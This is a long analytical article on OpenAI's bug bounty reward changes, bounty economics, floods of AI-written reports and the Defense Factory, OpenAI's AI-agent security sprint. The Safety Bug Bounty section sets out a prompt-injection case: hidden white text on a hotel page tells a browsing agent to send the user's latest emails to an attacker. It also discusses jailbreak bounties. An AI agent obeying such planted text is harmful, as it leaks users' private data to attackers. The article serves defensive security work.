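The window reaches back to about 3 October, so Hacktron's award of 1 September misses it by a month. A researcher whose report had been in the queue since August gets the new rate, while someone whose report OpenAI handled promptly in September keeps the old one. Any cut-off would have this effect on somebody, and OpenAI could have refused to pay anything extra for old reports. Back-payment also removes a reason to delay reporting before the next increase, when researchers who expect higher rates might otherwise hold back a finding and leave users exposed.

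### From $20,000 to $100,000

| Date | What OpenAI did | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Opened the bug bounty | $20,000 |
| March 2025 | Raised the maximum for exceptional findings | $100,000 |
| March 2026 | Opened the separate Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 |
| July 2026 | Turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme | $50,000 |
| November 2026 | Raised the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws and added bonuses | $100,000 base, $171,925 with bonuses |

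The programme started on 11 April 2023 with rewards from $200 for low-severity findings to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". Fortune complained at the time that OpenAI had barely explained what would count as exceptional.

In the March 2025 post that set the $100,000 maximum, OpenAI reserved it for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". That wording is imprecise and leaves the company free to decide case by case. Some imprecision is unavoidable, since nobody can list flaws that nobody has thought of yet, but it makes the top reward hard to plan for. A researcher who spends three months on one difficult target may earn $100,000 or, if OpenAI grades the result as an ordinary critical flaw, no more than $30,000. Before November, the maximum for an ordinary critical flaw was probably around $6,500. The increase has therefore made ambitious work on OpenAI's products much less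 risky, even though the top base reward stayed the same.

Abdullahi reported that OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by the time of the 2025 increase, or about nine a month. If the average reward had stayed at the $1,287.50 of the first weeks, OpenAI would have paid about $270,000 over two years, less than two payouts at today's maximum. The real total is probably different, because the mix of findings will have changed, but the estimate shows roughly how small the programme was for a company of OpenAI's size.

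The promotion for access-control flaws, which ran from 26 March to 30 April 2025, looks like a forerunner of the new campaigns. In both cases OpenAI pays more for a limited time to draw researchers towards one kind of problem, though the 2025 promotion covered a type of flaw and the new campaigns cover recently launched features. The 2025 promotion seems to have doubled the reward, while the new bonus for recent features adds 30%, but the base is now much higher for anything above low severity.

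### What OpenAI does not pay for

The most detailed public lists of exclusions date from the launch in 2023, and OpenAI may have changed some items since. GBHackers and TechTarget both published parts of the list. It ruled out several methods of attack:

- guessing keys or passwords by brute force, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts
- fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with random or malformed input to see whether it breaks
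- social engineering, in other words tricking people, such as employees, into giving access
- using stolen or leaked credentials

OpenAI has good reasons not to invite thousands of strangers to try these methods, even though criminals use all of them and leaked passwords are among the easiest ways into a company. Brute force and fuzzing can slow a service for its users, and a researcher who tricks an employee experiments on someone who never agreed to take part. A company can better test these attacks with a red team under contract, because it knows who the attackers are and can stop them.

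OpenAI also excluded findings that tend to be harmless on their own, such as error messages without proof that anyone can exploit them, weaknesses that affect only outdated browsers, and clickjacking, where a web page tricks someone into clicking a hidden button. Automated scanners produce such findings in large numbers. OpenAI excluded dormant open-source projects too.

Melissa Bischoping, a research director at the security company Tanium, told SiliconANGLE that such limits often help a company keep up with reports, and that the company may still work on the excluded problems internally. That is fair, but outsiders have to trust that the internal work happens. Hacktron's attack began on an excluded site, the community forum, though OpenAI still paid for the flaw on its side.

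The largest exclusion in 2023 was for model behaviour. OpenAI did not pay people for getting ChatGPT to explain how to do something harmful, and asked them to report it through a separate form. According to TechRadar, OpenAI argued that such problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The argument has some merit. An engineer can fix the file-download flaw by adding one missing check, then test that the flaw is gone. When a model gives dangerous advice in response to one phrasing, blocking that phrasing leaves many others, and the fix may require new training. But the argument works less well for AI agents, which can send an email or change code. If an agent forwards a user's private documents to a stranger, the user is harmed whether or not the cause counts as a vulnerability.

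### The Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026, covers some of these issues. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* lists the program's main areas as risks from agents, exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information, and account and platform integrity.

The agent risks include attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks an AI system. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotel prices, and one hotel's page might contain white text on a white background telling the agent to open the user's inbox and send the latest messages to the attacker's address. The attack can succeed even if the browser and the server work as intended, because the agent mistakes the hidden text for an instruction from its user.

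SecurityWeek lists the Atlas browser, Codex, Operator, Connectors and other ChatGPT tools among the products where OpenAI wants people to look for such problems. The programme also accepts flaws in connectors and in integrations that use MCP, a standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data, if someone could use them to cause material harm. It accepts ways around OpenAI's protections against abuse too. Quinn, writing for the Scottish technology site Digit, says it also covers cases where a model carries out a forbidden or harmful action at scale, or reveals proprietary information related to its reasoning.

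Ordinary jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, earn nothing here either. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone can easily find with a search engine. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside the listed categories, case by case, if they have a direct path to user harm and a specific fix. The second condition is a softer version of the 2023 argument, since OpenAI still prefers problems that an engineer can fix and close.

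The programme pays up to $7,500 for severe problems that the researcher can reproduce consistently. Attacks on a model are harder to reproduce than flaws in ordinary software, such as the file-download flaw, which works every time. A model may follow the hidden instruction on one visit to the hotel page and ignore it on the next, so a researcher may have to run the same attack dozens of times to show that it works reliably.

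When the safety programme opened in March, OpenAI offered up to $7,500 for reporting a severe safety problem. If the old range of security rewards still applied then, that was slightly more than the $6,500 maximum for an ordinary critical vulnerability. In November OpenAI raised only the security rewards, so the maximum for a critical vulnerability is now four times that for a severe safety problem.

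The programme a report ends up in therefore matters more. Both run on Bugcrowd, and ITPro reports that OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the submissions together, so either team may handle a given report. Some findings will be hard to classify. If the hijacked agent sends out private messages, a researcher can describe the cause as a model that followed the wrong instruction, which is a safety problem, or as missing access controls around the inbox, which is a vulnerability. Researchers now have a clear financial reason to describe it as a vulnerability. That may be useful, since missing access controls are something engineers can fix.

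OpenAI pays well for one kind of jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July that its bounty for biological risks would become an ongoing private programme, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. To earn it, a researcher has to defeat the safeguards on a biosafety challenge set by OpenAI. OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success. The fixed challenge avoids much of the old objection to paying for model behaviour, because both sides know beforehand what counts as a success. The $50,000 reward also shows that the $7,500 ceiling reflects a choice about priorities, since OpenAI will pay considerably more for a failure of its models when it considers the possible harm great enough.

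## What larger rewards can be expected to bring in

Higher rewards tend to bring a bug bounty a few more valid reports. Google is the only large company to have published detailed data on a reward increase, and its most valuable reports increased much more steeply than its valid reports overall. But Google raised its rewards in 2024, before AI tools became good at finding flaws. AI has since changed both the cost of searching for flaws and the number of worthless reports.

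### What a researcher weighs

A researcher thinking of spending a week on ChatGPT has to guess how likely they are to find a flaw, whether somebody else will report it first, what OpenAI would pay, and what else they could do with the week. Only the first valid report of a flaw earns a bounty, so whoever comes second has worked for nothing. The expected profit is roughly:

chance of finding a flaw × chance of being first × reward − cost of the search

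Suppose the search takes 40 hours and the researcher values an hour at $75, so the search costs $3,000. They have a 30% chance of finding something and, if they do, a 70% chance of being first. With a $6,000 reward, the search brings in $1,260 on average, for an expected loss of $1,740. With a $24,000 reward, it brings in $5,040, for an expected profit of $2,040. In this invented example, a fourfold increase can make a target worth attacking for someone who would otherwise have ignored it.

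Besides money, researchers also care about reputation and legal risk. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) presents a mathematical model that adds a gain in reputation to the reward for every valid report. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a survey of 1,698 top researchers on HackerOne, a Bugcrowd competitor. Nearly a quarter had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble.

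A researcher can also sell the flaw to a broker or a criminal. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has suggested that this temptation depends on the industry, since stolen bank accounts are easier to turn into money than stolen social media logins. In Sridhar and Ng's data, financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than comparable companies in other industries, a large gap given that the median programme gets four. That is consistent with Stamos's suggestion, but financial companies may also have fewer flaws to report.

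### How AI changes the sums

Many researchers now use AI to look for vulnerabilities. In late November 2025, Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, began asking bounty hunters whether they had used it. The share of reports whose submitters said yes rose from 16% to about 66% by spring, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026).

In the example above, suppose an AI agent that costs $100 to run cuts the search to 10 hours, lowering the total cost from $3,000 to $850. But rivals have the same agent, so the chance of being first falls by half, to 35%.

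| Expected profit | $6,000 reward | $24,000 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | −$1,740 | +$2,040 |
| With AI, which rivals also use | −$220 | +$1,670 |

AI removes most of the loss a researcher would expect from searching for bugs at the old reward, so one who wants the credit might now search anyway. At the new reward, AI slightly lowers the researcher's expected profit because the extra competition costs more than the saved time is worth.

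Competition to find the same flaws is real, though nobody has measured it well since AI tools spread. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free data-transfer tool built into most phones, cars and computers. He writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the project now easily gets very detailed duplicates of the same report. Oyama and colleagues cite older figures from the research organisation RAND, which found that someone else discovered under 1% of flaws within 90 days and about 40% over fourteen years.

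Criminals save the same time on the search, and they don't have to write a report, stay within a scope or wait for a reviewer. Having more honest people searching does hinder criminals, because they can't use next month a flaw that someone reports today. How much it hinders them depends on whether the two groups look for the same flaws. RAND thought its low rates of overlap partly reflected different targets and techniques, but those differences may shrink if everybody asks the same few models where to look.

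AI should lower broker prices for ordinary flaws by making them more plentiful, but it may raise prices for flaws that the models keep missing.

### What research says about pay

Economists use elasticity to measure how strongly supply responds to price. An elasticity of 0.2 means a 1% rise in pay increases the number of reports by about 0.2%.

Sridhar and Ng made the first academic estimate of how bounty size affects the number of valid bug reports. They used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, with over 3,800 monthly observations and more than 50,000 valid reports. Their model related each programme's monthly number of valid reports to its average bounty, controlling for factors such as industry, revenue and the programme's age. Researchers barely responded to pay, with an elasticity at the median of between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that a 10% higher bounty was associated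 with about 1% to 2% more valid reports.

If that applied to OpenAI, quadrupling rewards would multiply the number of valid reports by about 1.15 to 1.32 (4^0.1 to 4^0.2). The study's main regression gives a similar increase of about 27%, or roughly 1.1 additional reports a month for a programme that gets four.

OpenAI rewarded about nine submissions a month in its programme's first two years. At that rate, the larger rewards would bring in one to three more a month. Each additional report would cost between 13 and 24 times the old average reward, because OpenAI would also pay four times as much for the nine it would have received anyway. That could still be worth the money if one of them prevents a serious breach, and the actual cost should be lower because OpenAI did not announce an increase for low-severity flaws.

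There are good reasons to think the estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 is too low. Sridhar and Ng say so themselves, because they had no data on how severe the bugs were. They took steps to separate cause from effect for fix times and for the arrival of new programmes, but not for bounties. If companies raised pay when reports fell, high pay would look less effective than it was. HackerOne's programme managers also told them that beginners care least about pay and the best researchers care most.

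A newer study, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), supports the managers. It uses Google's internal records. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for its least important systems unchanged. The researchers compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 vulnerabilities reported by 487 people, and checked the results against two Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same.

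| Flaws at Google | Per month before | Per month after | Average pay before | Average pay after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | | More than doubled | 7.24 |

The overall elasticity is not quite comparable with Sridhar and Ng's, though the two figures look similar. Wang and colleagues divide the percentage change in flaws by the percentage change in pay, which differs from the exponent in the example when changes are this large. Converted to an exponent, Google's overall figure is about 0.31, so a fourfold increase in pay would mean about 1.5 times as many valid reports. It would mean about 1.7 times as many valid reports of high or critical severity.

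For Tier 0, the same conversion predicts about 50 times as many flaws, which is not credible. The underlying estimate is based on about six flaws before the increase and 20 after it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Tier 0 still has the clearest evidence that pay made a difference, because the number of flaws in that group jumped when the new rewards took effect. For all flaws together, the evidence of a jump was inconclusive.

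The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were very productive, and some experienced researchers turned to Tier 0. The share of flaws from the second-lowest tier fell by half, so Google partly got better reports in place of mediocre ones. For a company with limited time to read reports, that is arguably more useful than getting more of them.

### Rare flaws and AI-assisted searchers

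The larger rewards may not bring OpenAI a rush of spectacular findings. Google got its biggest response where it had roughly tripled its top reward, but OpenAI left its top base bounty unchanged, as Pogorelec reported. OpenAI mainly raised pay by severity, and at Google the response was only a little stronger for flaws of high or critical severity than for the rest. However, OpenAI's new $30,000 ceiling for critical flaws applies only to core products, which resembles Google's tiers, so the response for those products could be stronger than severity alone would suggest.

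AI makes all of these estimates less certain. Sridhar and Ng's data end in January 2020, and Wang and colleagues stopped their main analysis at the end of 2024 to exclude the effects of AI tools.

Researchers who use AI may respond more to larger bounties than those who don't. A person can only work so many hours, but they can run ten agents instead of one if the expected reward covers the cost. A higher reward can also fund slower, more expensive searches with the strongest models.

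However, ten people who run the same model on the same product may mostly find the same flaws, and OpenAI will pay for each flaw once. Easy flaws also become scarcer over time. On HackerOne, programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th. OpenAI is also now using its own models to search its code before outsiders do. More AI-assisted searching will probably increase the number of reports much more than the number of distinct flaws found.

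### How the ceiling compares with other prices

OpenAI's base reward of $100,000 is almost the same as Google's $101,010. Bonuses can raise OpenAI's payment, though Google's reviewers can also adjust rewards for quality. Both companies' rewards may be well below Apple's, which Apple advertised in its 2025 bounty changes as "the industry's top awards".

The programmes differ more than their names suggest. Researchers in Apple's programme attack phones and computers that people own, while those in OpenAI's mostly attack services that run on the company's servers. Microsoft's Zero Day Quest concentrates on AI and cloud services, so it is closer to OpenAI's programme. Anthropic's 2025 bounty tested the safety defenses around its models, so it is most comparable to OpenAI's private programme for biological risks.

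Wang and colleagues write that brokers' offers tend to be orders of magnitude higher than bug bounties, but for a much narrower set of flaws. OpenAI's top base reward is $100,000, so ten times that would be $1 million, and a hundred times would be $10 million.

A bounty hunter can get paid just for showing that a flaw exists, and the company then fixes it, but a broker's customer wants a dependable way in that stays open and that few others know about. OpenAI can fix a flaw in ChatGPT for everyone at once, whereas a phone stays vulnerable until its owner installs the update. Most ChatGPT flaws should therefore be less attractive to brokers, although a secret route to OpenAI's unreleased models might be worth a great deal to a foreign government.

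OpenAI can't outbid every buyer, but it probably doesn't need to, because many researchers would never sell to criminals and a bounty lets them earn money legally. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes an older study, conducted with researchers from MIT and Harvard, which found that price alone does not control this market. Paying for better tools for finding flaws was a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stock of unknown ones. By that reasoning, OpenAI's subsidised model access for defenders could do more than its bounties.

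### Floods of AI-written reports

curl ran a paid bug bounty from April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, over 15% of the reports were real. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, as people sent in flaws that an AI model had made up or misunderstood. At 15%, the maintainers had to read about seven reports to find one vulnerability. At 5%, they had to read 20, and each false one could take a long time to disprove. Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for invented reports.

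In March curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne, still without paying for them. Reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them showed signs of AI use, and 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities. That meant curl was getting at least six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as in 2025.

This suggests that better tools can change the number of valid reports far more than a fourfold pay rise would, based on the older estimates. It doesn't prove that pay has no effect, because the models improved at the same time and curl is a prestigious target whose code anyone can read.

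The good reports then became a burden too. By late spring curl was receiving more than one a day, and the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could recover. Stenberg (2026) later announced curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, which someone had reported with no prospect of a bounty.

curl had suffered more than most. HackerOne's figures showed that report volumes at the open-source projects Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose. By spring the problem had spread, and it had reached the platform that handles OpenAI's reports. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings.

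Platforms and companies responded in several ways:

- Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for people who mass-submit careless reports in the hope that a few will pay.
- HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid over $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in widely used software. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* shows that the stated reason was a lack of capacity to fix flaws, and not just bad reports.
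- Google stopped accepting AI reports in March, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), although it is unclear which of its programmes this covered.
- Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April.
- Immunefi, another bounty platform, limited new researchers to one report a day until they had earned their first payment.
- Cantina, also a bounty platform, introduced a deposit for each report. It keeps the money if the report is spam and returns it if the researcher made an honest mistake.

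### What GitHub changed in July 2026

GitHub, the code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, first tightened its rules. In a spring post, it asked for a working proof of concept with every report and replaced cash with company merchandise for low-risk findings. It said it did not object to AI as long as researchers checked the output.

The queue kept growing. For reports from 27 July onwards, GitHub (2026) cut its public rewards and created a permanent, invitation-only programme with higher ones:

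| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public programme had previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, and GitHub cut the rewards at every other level by at least half too, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers can qualify for the VIP programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Those without a sufficient record on HackerOne get up to four initial submissions to prove themselves.

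GitHub wanted fewer weak reports and more time for the people who send good ones. Unlike OpenAI, which has kept its reward ranges, GitHub also switched to fixed amounts, because ranges left researchers unsure what they would earn and gave its staff extra work.

GitHub risks putting off talented newcomers, who helped make Google's increase a success. A first-time researcher who reports a critical flaw gets $10,000 from GitHub and could get up to $30,000 from OpenAI before bonuses. GitHub reduces that risk by giving researchers VIP rates after a single critical finding.

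### Do OpenAI's bonuses solve the problem?

They help with sorting and rewarding good work, but they do little to discourage bad reports. Someone could have an AI model write 100 reports, submit them unchecked and get lucky with one. If the reward for that one rises from $1,250 to $5,000, the spammer earns four times as much as before and misses out on a quality bonus of only $750. At half an hour per report, OpenAI's reviewers would spend 50 hours on the batch.

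If each report required a $50 deposit, the spammer would lose $4,950 on the 99 bad ones, almost the whole reward. As far as the coverage shows, OpenAI's new rules contain no such penalty, so OpenAI relies on Bugcrowd's bans and other controls to keep spammers out.

OpenAI's loyalty tiers resemble GitHub's VIP programme but offer smaller bonuses. The top tier adds 15% to a payment, while GitHub pays its VIPs three to four times the public rate. OpenAI's approach is better for newcomers but gives researchers less reason to protect their reputation. The tiers would be more useful against a flood of reports if OpenAI also used them to decide which reports to read first, but it has not announced that it will.

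One argument for lenient anti-spam rules comes from a model by Oyama and colleagues, in which the rules make honest researchers spend time or money but don't affect attackers, who never file reports. In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The company saves money on reading reports but suffers more successful attacks, and the damage is worst for companies with the most to lose. The platform may not notice the problem, because each remaining researcher wins more often.

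However, the model leaves out worthless reports, so it misses the main benefit of the rules it is used to criticise. Its conclusion can also reverse under different assumptions about what attackers gain. It is more convincing on the narrower point that a filter that stops only bad reports is better than a requirement that burdens everyone who submits one.

Such filters are hard to build. The security company GitGuardian found that reviewers had closed reports of leaked private keys without payment because they wanted proof of exploitation, which would have required an actual attack. OpenAI is better placed than most to avoid this problem, since its agents already reproduce suspected flaws in isolated copies of its services. If they did the same for incoming reports, a newcomer's working proof of concept could get quick attention, while most invented flaws would never reach a human reviewer.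 The quality bonus would then also help with filtering, because it pays researchers to supply evidence a machine can test.

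## How a security sprint with AI models works

OpenAI's agents already check suspected flaws for its own engineers as part of the Defense Factory. The company began building this system during the earlier sprint, when it declared an internal "code red" and put security ahead of everything except critical business operations. That sprint is the best available guide to the next one because OpenAI has described it step by step and admits that several things went wrong.

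The Defense Factory connects tools that most large companies already have, such as code scanners and issue trackers, to AI agents and isolated test environments. The agents follow written instructions called skills, each covering one recurring job, such as checking a finding. OpenAI's earlier security agent, Aardvark, already automated part of this process. It tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment and attached a patch by Codex for a person to review, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. The Defense Factory adds the administrative work before and after these steps: keeping a list of systems, finding the team responsible for each, and checking that a fix has reached the servers.

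### Choosing the systems

Large companies rarely have a complete list of the systems they run. In OpenAI's process, agents compare cloud records, deployment settings and ownership data, then link each address that outsiders can reach to the code behind it and the team in charge, noting any gaps in the records. They also set the scope of the review and map the trust boundaries between parts of the system, using skills listed in OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a slide deck for other companies.

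The usual failure at this stage is leaving a system off the list, which means nobody searches it. If agents build the list from OpenAI's own cloud records, they could easily miss the forum that Hacktron attacked in July, because another company hosts it.

While Codex was still building the list, OpenAI staff gathered existing findings into a shared backlog and started on the urgent ones. Many of the 53 urgent or high-priority issues that OpenAI closed on the first day were therefore probably known already. If so, that number is better evidence of how much staff can fix when managers clear their calendars than of what the models can find.

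The playbook sets out a similar plan for six weeks. Urgent repairs start at once and run alongside the inventory, the test environments and the writing of skills. The deck calls for managers to pause lower-priority projects and name an executive who is responsible for the result. Freeing up staff will be the hardest part for most companies. OpenAI could spare a quarter of its product engineers, but a company with eight engineers would struggle to spare two for six weeks.

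### Giving the agents access

An agent that only reads code can be wrong about how the service behaves, so it also needs a running copy of the service to test. OpenAI creates a new copy for each run and deletes it afterwards, so nothing left over from one test carries into the next. A central system manages the passwords and keys, and OpenAI monitors the agents that run its cyber models.

These copies became a bottleneck in the earlier sprint. A service that runs well on a company's servers may not start elsewhere because a component is missing or a setting differs. OpenAI began with selected services that it could run repeatedly, then worked through the problems.

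A copy that starts but only partly works is arguably worse. If the test copy of the earlier chat service has no connection to its file storage, every attempt to open a stranger's file will fail, and a careless agent would conclude that the ownership check is in place. OpenAI had to learn to tell findings that did not reproduce from tests that had not run properly.

People decided what the agents could change separately from how much work they could do. For instance, an agent might scan a whole repository unsupervised long before anyone lets it change any code. OpenAI started with small batches that people reviewed, and removed manual steps as it came to trust the results.

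### Searching for candidate flaws

The agents read the code alongside the list of systems and a description of likely attacks, and look for ways to combine weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, they look for programming mistakes but also for configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems, the mundane weaknesses that CSIS worried defenders would neglect. Existing vulnerability reports go into the same pool of candidates.

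OpenAI has published more about how agents divide up a search in a separate project on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes four kinds of agent:

- Scouts go through millions of lines of code and pick the parts that deserve a closer look.
- Analysts read those parts and flag suspicious logic.
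- Triage agents start isolated virtual machines to check whether the suspected flaws are real.
- Exploit agents test whether an attacker could use a flaw despite the kernel's built-in protections.

Dividing the work this way saves money, because analysts closely read only the code that scouts pick out. But a flaw in code the scouts pass over may go unnoticed, however good the analysts are.

A search like this produces many duplicates. OpenAI identified 37% of its sprint findings as repeats, and stopped sending findings to teams until it got better at merging them. Merging is hard because similar reports may not share a cause. Ten pages of the chat service may lack an ownership check because they all call the same faulty routine, so one repair fixes them all. But if the pages use ten separate routines, each missing its own check, an agent that merges the reports hides nine open flaws, which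 is worse than leaving a few duplicates in the queue.

### Reproducing and ranking the findings

OpenAI's agents reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software. After that test, 0.81% were false positives, so reproduction evidently removes many false alarms. The 80.5% they did not reproduce were not all false alarms, since some tests could not run properly and others were inconclusive.

It is also unclear whether the 19.5% is a share of all findings or only of those left after merging. The table shows the results under both readings for 1,000 findings, assuming one fix for each flaw that the agents reproduce. It also uses OpenAI's figure of 0.53% for fixes the company had to withdraw.

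| | 19.5% of all findings | 19.5% of findings left after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Initial findings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after merging duplicates | 630 | 630 |
| Reproduced in running software | 195 | 123 |
| False positives among those | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Fixes withdrawn | 1 | 0 or 1 |

On either reading, engineers get 120 to 200 well-supported findings instead of 1,000 of uneven quality. This greatly reduces review time, which probably matters more than any improvement in the search itself.

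OpenAI does not explain how it decided which of the reproduced findings were false, and it does not say how many real flaws the agents failed to reproduce. A strict test can achieve a very low false-positive rate by rejecting every finding that is hard to reproduce. Flaws that depend on exact timing, or on two services interacting, are hard to trigger in a small test copy, and they can be among the most serious. OpenAI keeps inconclusive results attached to the finding so that somebody can return to them, but in a busy sprint it's easy to imagine that nobody will.

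Ranking decides which findings get attention first. To make the agents' grades more consistent, OpenAI had reviewers write down the priority they expected for each case and why. Whenever someone changed the instructions, it could then rerun the agents on the same cases and compare their grades with the reviewers' answers. Otherwise, a change that improves the grading of login flaws might worsen the grading of other flaws without anyone noticing.

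### Writing, testing and retesting the fixes

Routing findings to teams also improved during the sprint. At first, people had to work out who owned what. After OpenAI converted its service and ownership records into a form agents could use, the share of findings with an accepted assignment rose to 90.6%, with people handling the ambiguous cases. OpenAI warns in its instructions that assigning a finding to a team doesn't mean the team has acknowledged it.

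Codex wrote all of the patches, and agents tested them against running services. A patch can remove a flaw and still break something else. For example, if the chat service gives files only to their owner, that fixes the flaw but also locks out colleagues the owner has shared them with.

People reviewed the consequential changes. Having too few reviewers can undo the gains from the earlier steps, since a reviewer with 60 patches to approve by Friday will be tempted to trust the tests. According to the playbook, the financial software company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days, with agents writing the patches and people reviewing them. That is roughly 17 reviews a day, which is manageable for a team but hard for one person who has other work.

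The 0.53% rollback rate suggests that few patches did visible damage. It is weaker evidence that the patches worked, because an ineffective patch that breaks nothing would stay in place.

Only a retest of the live service can catch that. OpenAI had agents comment on the fixes they could confirm, but did not let them reopen cases automatically. A patch that is still being deployed looks the same in a retest as one that failed, so automatic reopening would have produced new false alarms.

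OpenAI's *Defense Factory* charts the urgent and high-priority findings that staff marked as finished over five weeks, but notes that this mark does not prove the repair was independently verified. The same caution applies to the 53 issues closed on the first day.

The playbook recommends that companies track coverage, the quality of findings, handoffs, verified fixes, and human effort and cost. OpenAI's account of its sprint includes useful numbers on quality and handoffs, but not the cost or the hours worked by the more than 250 people involved. Without those figures, other companies can't tell whether the same staff, equally freed from other work, would have found and fixed as much with ordinary tools.

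### What a large search costs, and who reviews it

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one run of the Linux project, the pipeline validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them, at an API cost of $1.2 million. All 948 were local privilege escalations, flaws that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

The cost comes to about $1,270 per vulnerability, including the searches that found nothing. This is almost what OpenAI paid for an average bounty report in the programme's first weeks, though most of those reports were about much smaller problems. A full takeover of a Linux machine is worth considerably more to an attacker. The $1.2 million covers only the use of the model, not the work of the engineers who built the pipeline or the maintainers who have to read the patches.

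Leong reports that the system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities. The agents turned about 55% of them into working takeovers. The other 776 may still be worth fixing, because a flaw that only crashes a server can do a lot of harm in a hospital.

Leong also opens the article by saying that OpenAI "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, which overstates the result. The agents drafted candidate patches, but a flaw in Linux is fixed only once the maintainers accept a patch and the people who run the machines install it. At an assumed two hours per patch, reviewing all 948 would take one maintainer about 47 working weeks.

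The maintainers already have more than enough to read. TechSpot (2026), citing figures from the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, reported that security researchers used to find around 500 recorded vulnerabilities per Linux release and now find close to 2,000. In July the kernel team published 432 vulnerabilities in two days. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reported that Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, responded that reviewing and patching each one individually was becoming impractical. Schaumann suggested updating every machine weekly instead, but conceded that this would be difficult for large organisations with long testing procedures.

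These counts overstate the danger somewhat, because almost any kernel bug fix that touches on security can get its own entry. The reading still takes time. OpenAI can assign more reviewers to its own services during a sprint, but it can't do that for the Linux maintainers.

### AI agents against human testers

OpenAI's figures include no comparison between its agents and people doing the same job. A December 2025 study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, made a similar comparison on a live university network with about 8,000 machines. Lin, Jones and colleagues tested ten security professionals, six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, their own system in which one agent directs several others.

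ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, against $60 for a professional tester. Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so how the researchers organised ARTEMIS and its agents seems to have mattered a great deal.

ARTEMIS had more false positives than the human testers and struggled with programs that require clicking through a graphical interface. Its 18% error rate is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.81%, because OpenAI's agents had the source code and could attack private copies of the services before reporting anything. Models have also become much stronger since the ARTEMIS test. I expect a rerun would favour the agents more, but one network and ten people give little basis for predicting by how much.

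### Daybreak and its tiers

Outsiders who want to run searches like these with OpenAI's models usually need Daybreak, because the ordinary models refuse most advanced security work. OpenAI launched the programme on 11 May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Daybreak to Counter Anthropic’s Mythos*. It has two tiers. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue gives access to its general models for defensive work, with fewer unnecessary refusals. Daybreak Red gives access to specialised cyber models for authorised research, with extra checks on who uses them.

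SiliconANGLE reported how often the models completed the requests in an OpenAI benchmark of advanced security tasks:

| Model or tier | Intended use | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary version | General use | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, investigating and fixing flaws | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model | Advanced security research | 95% |

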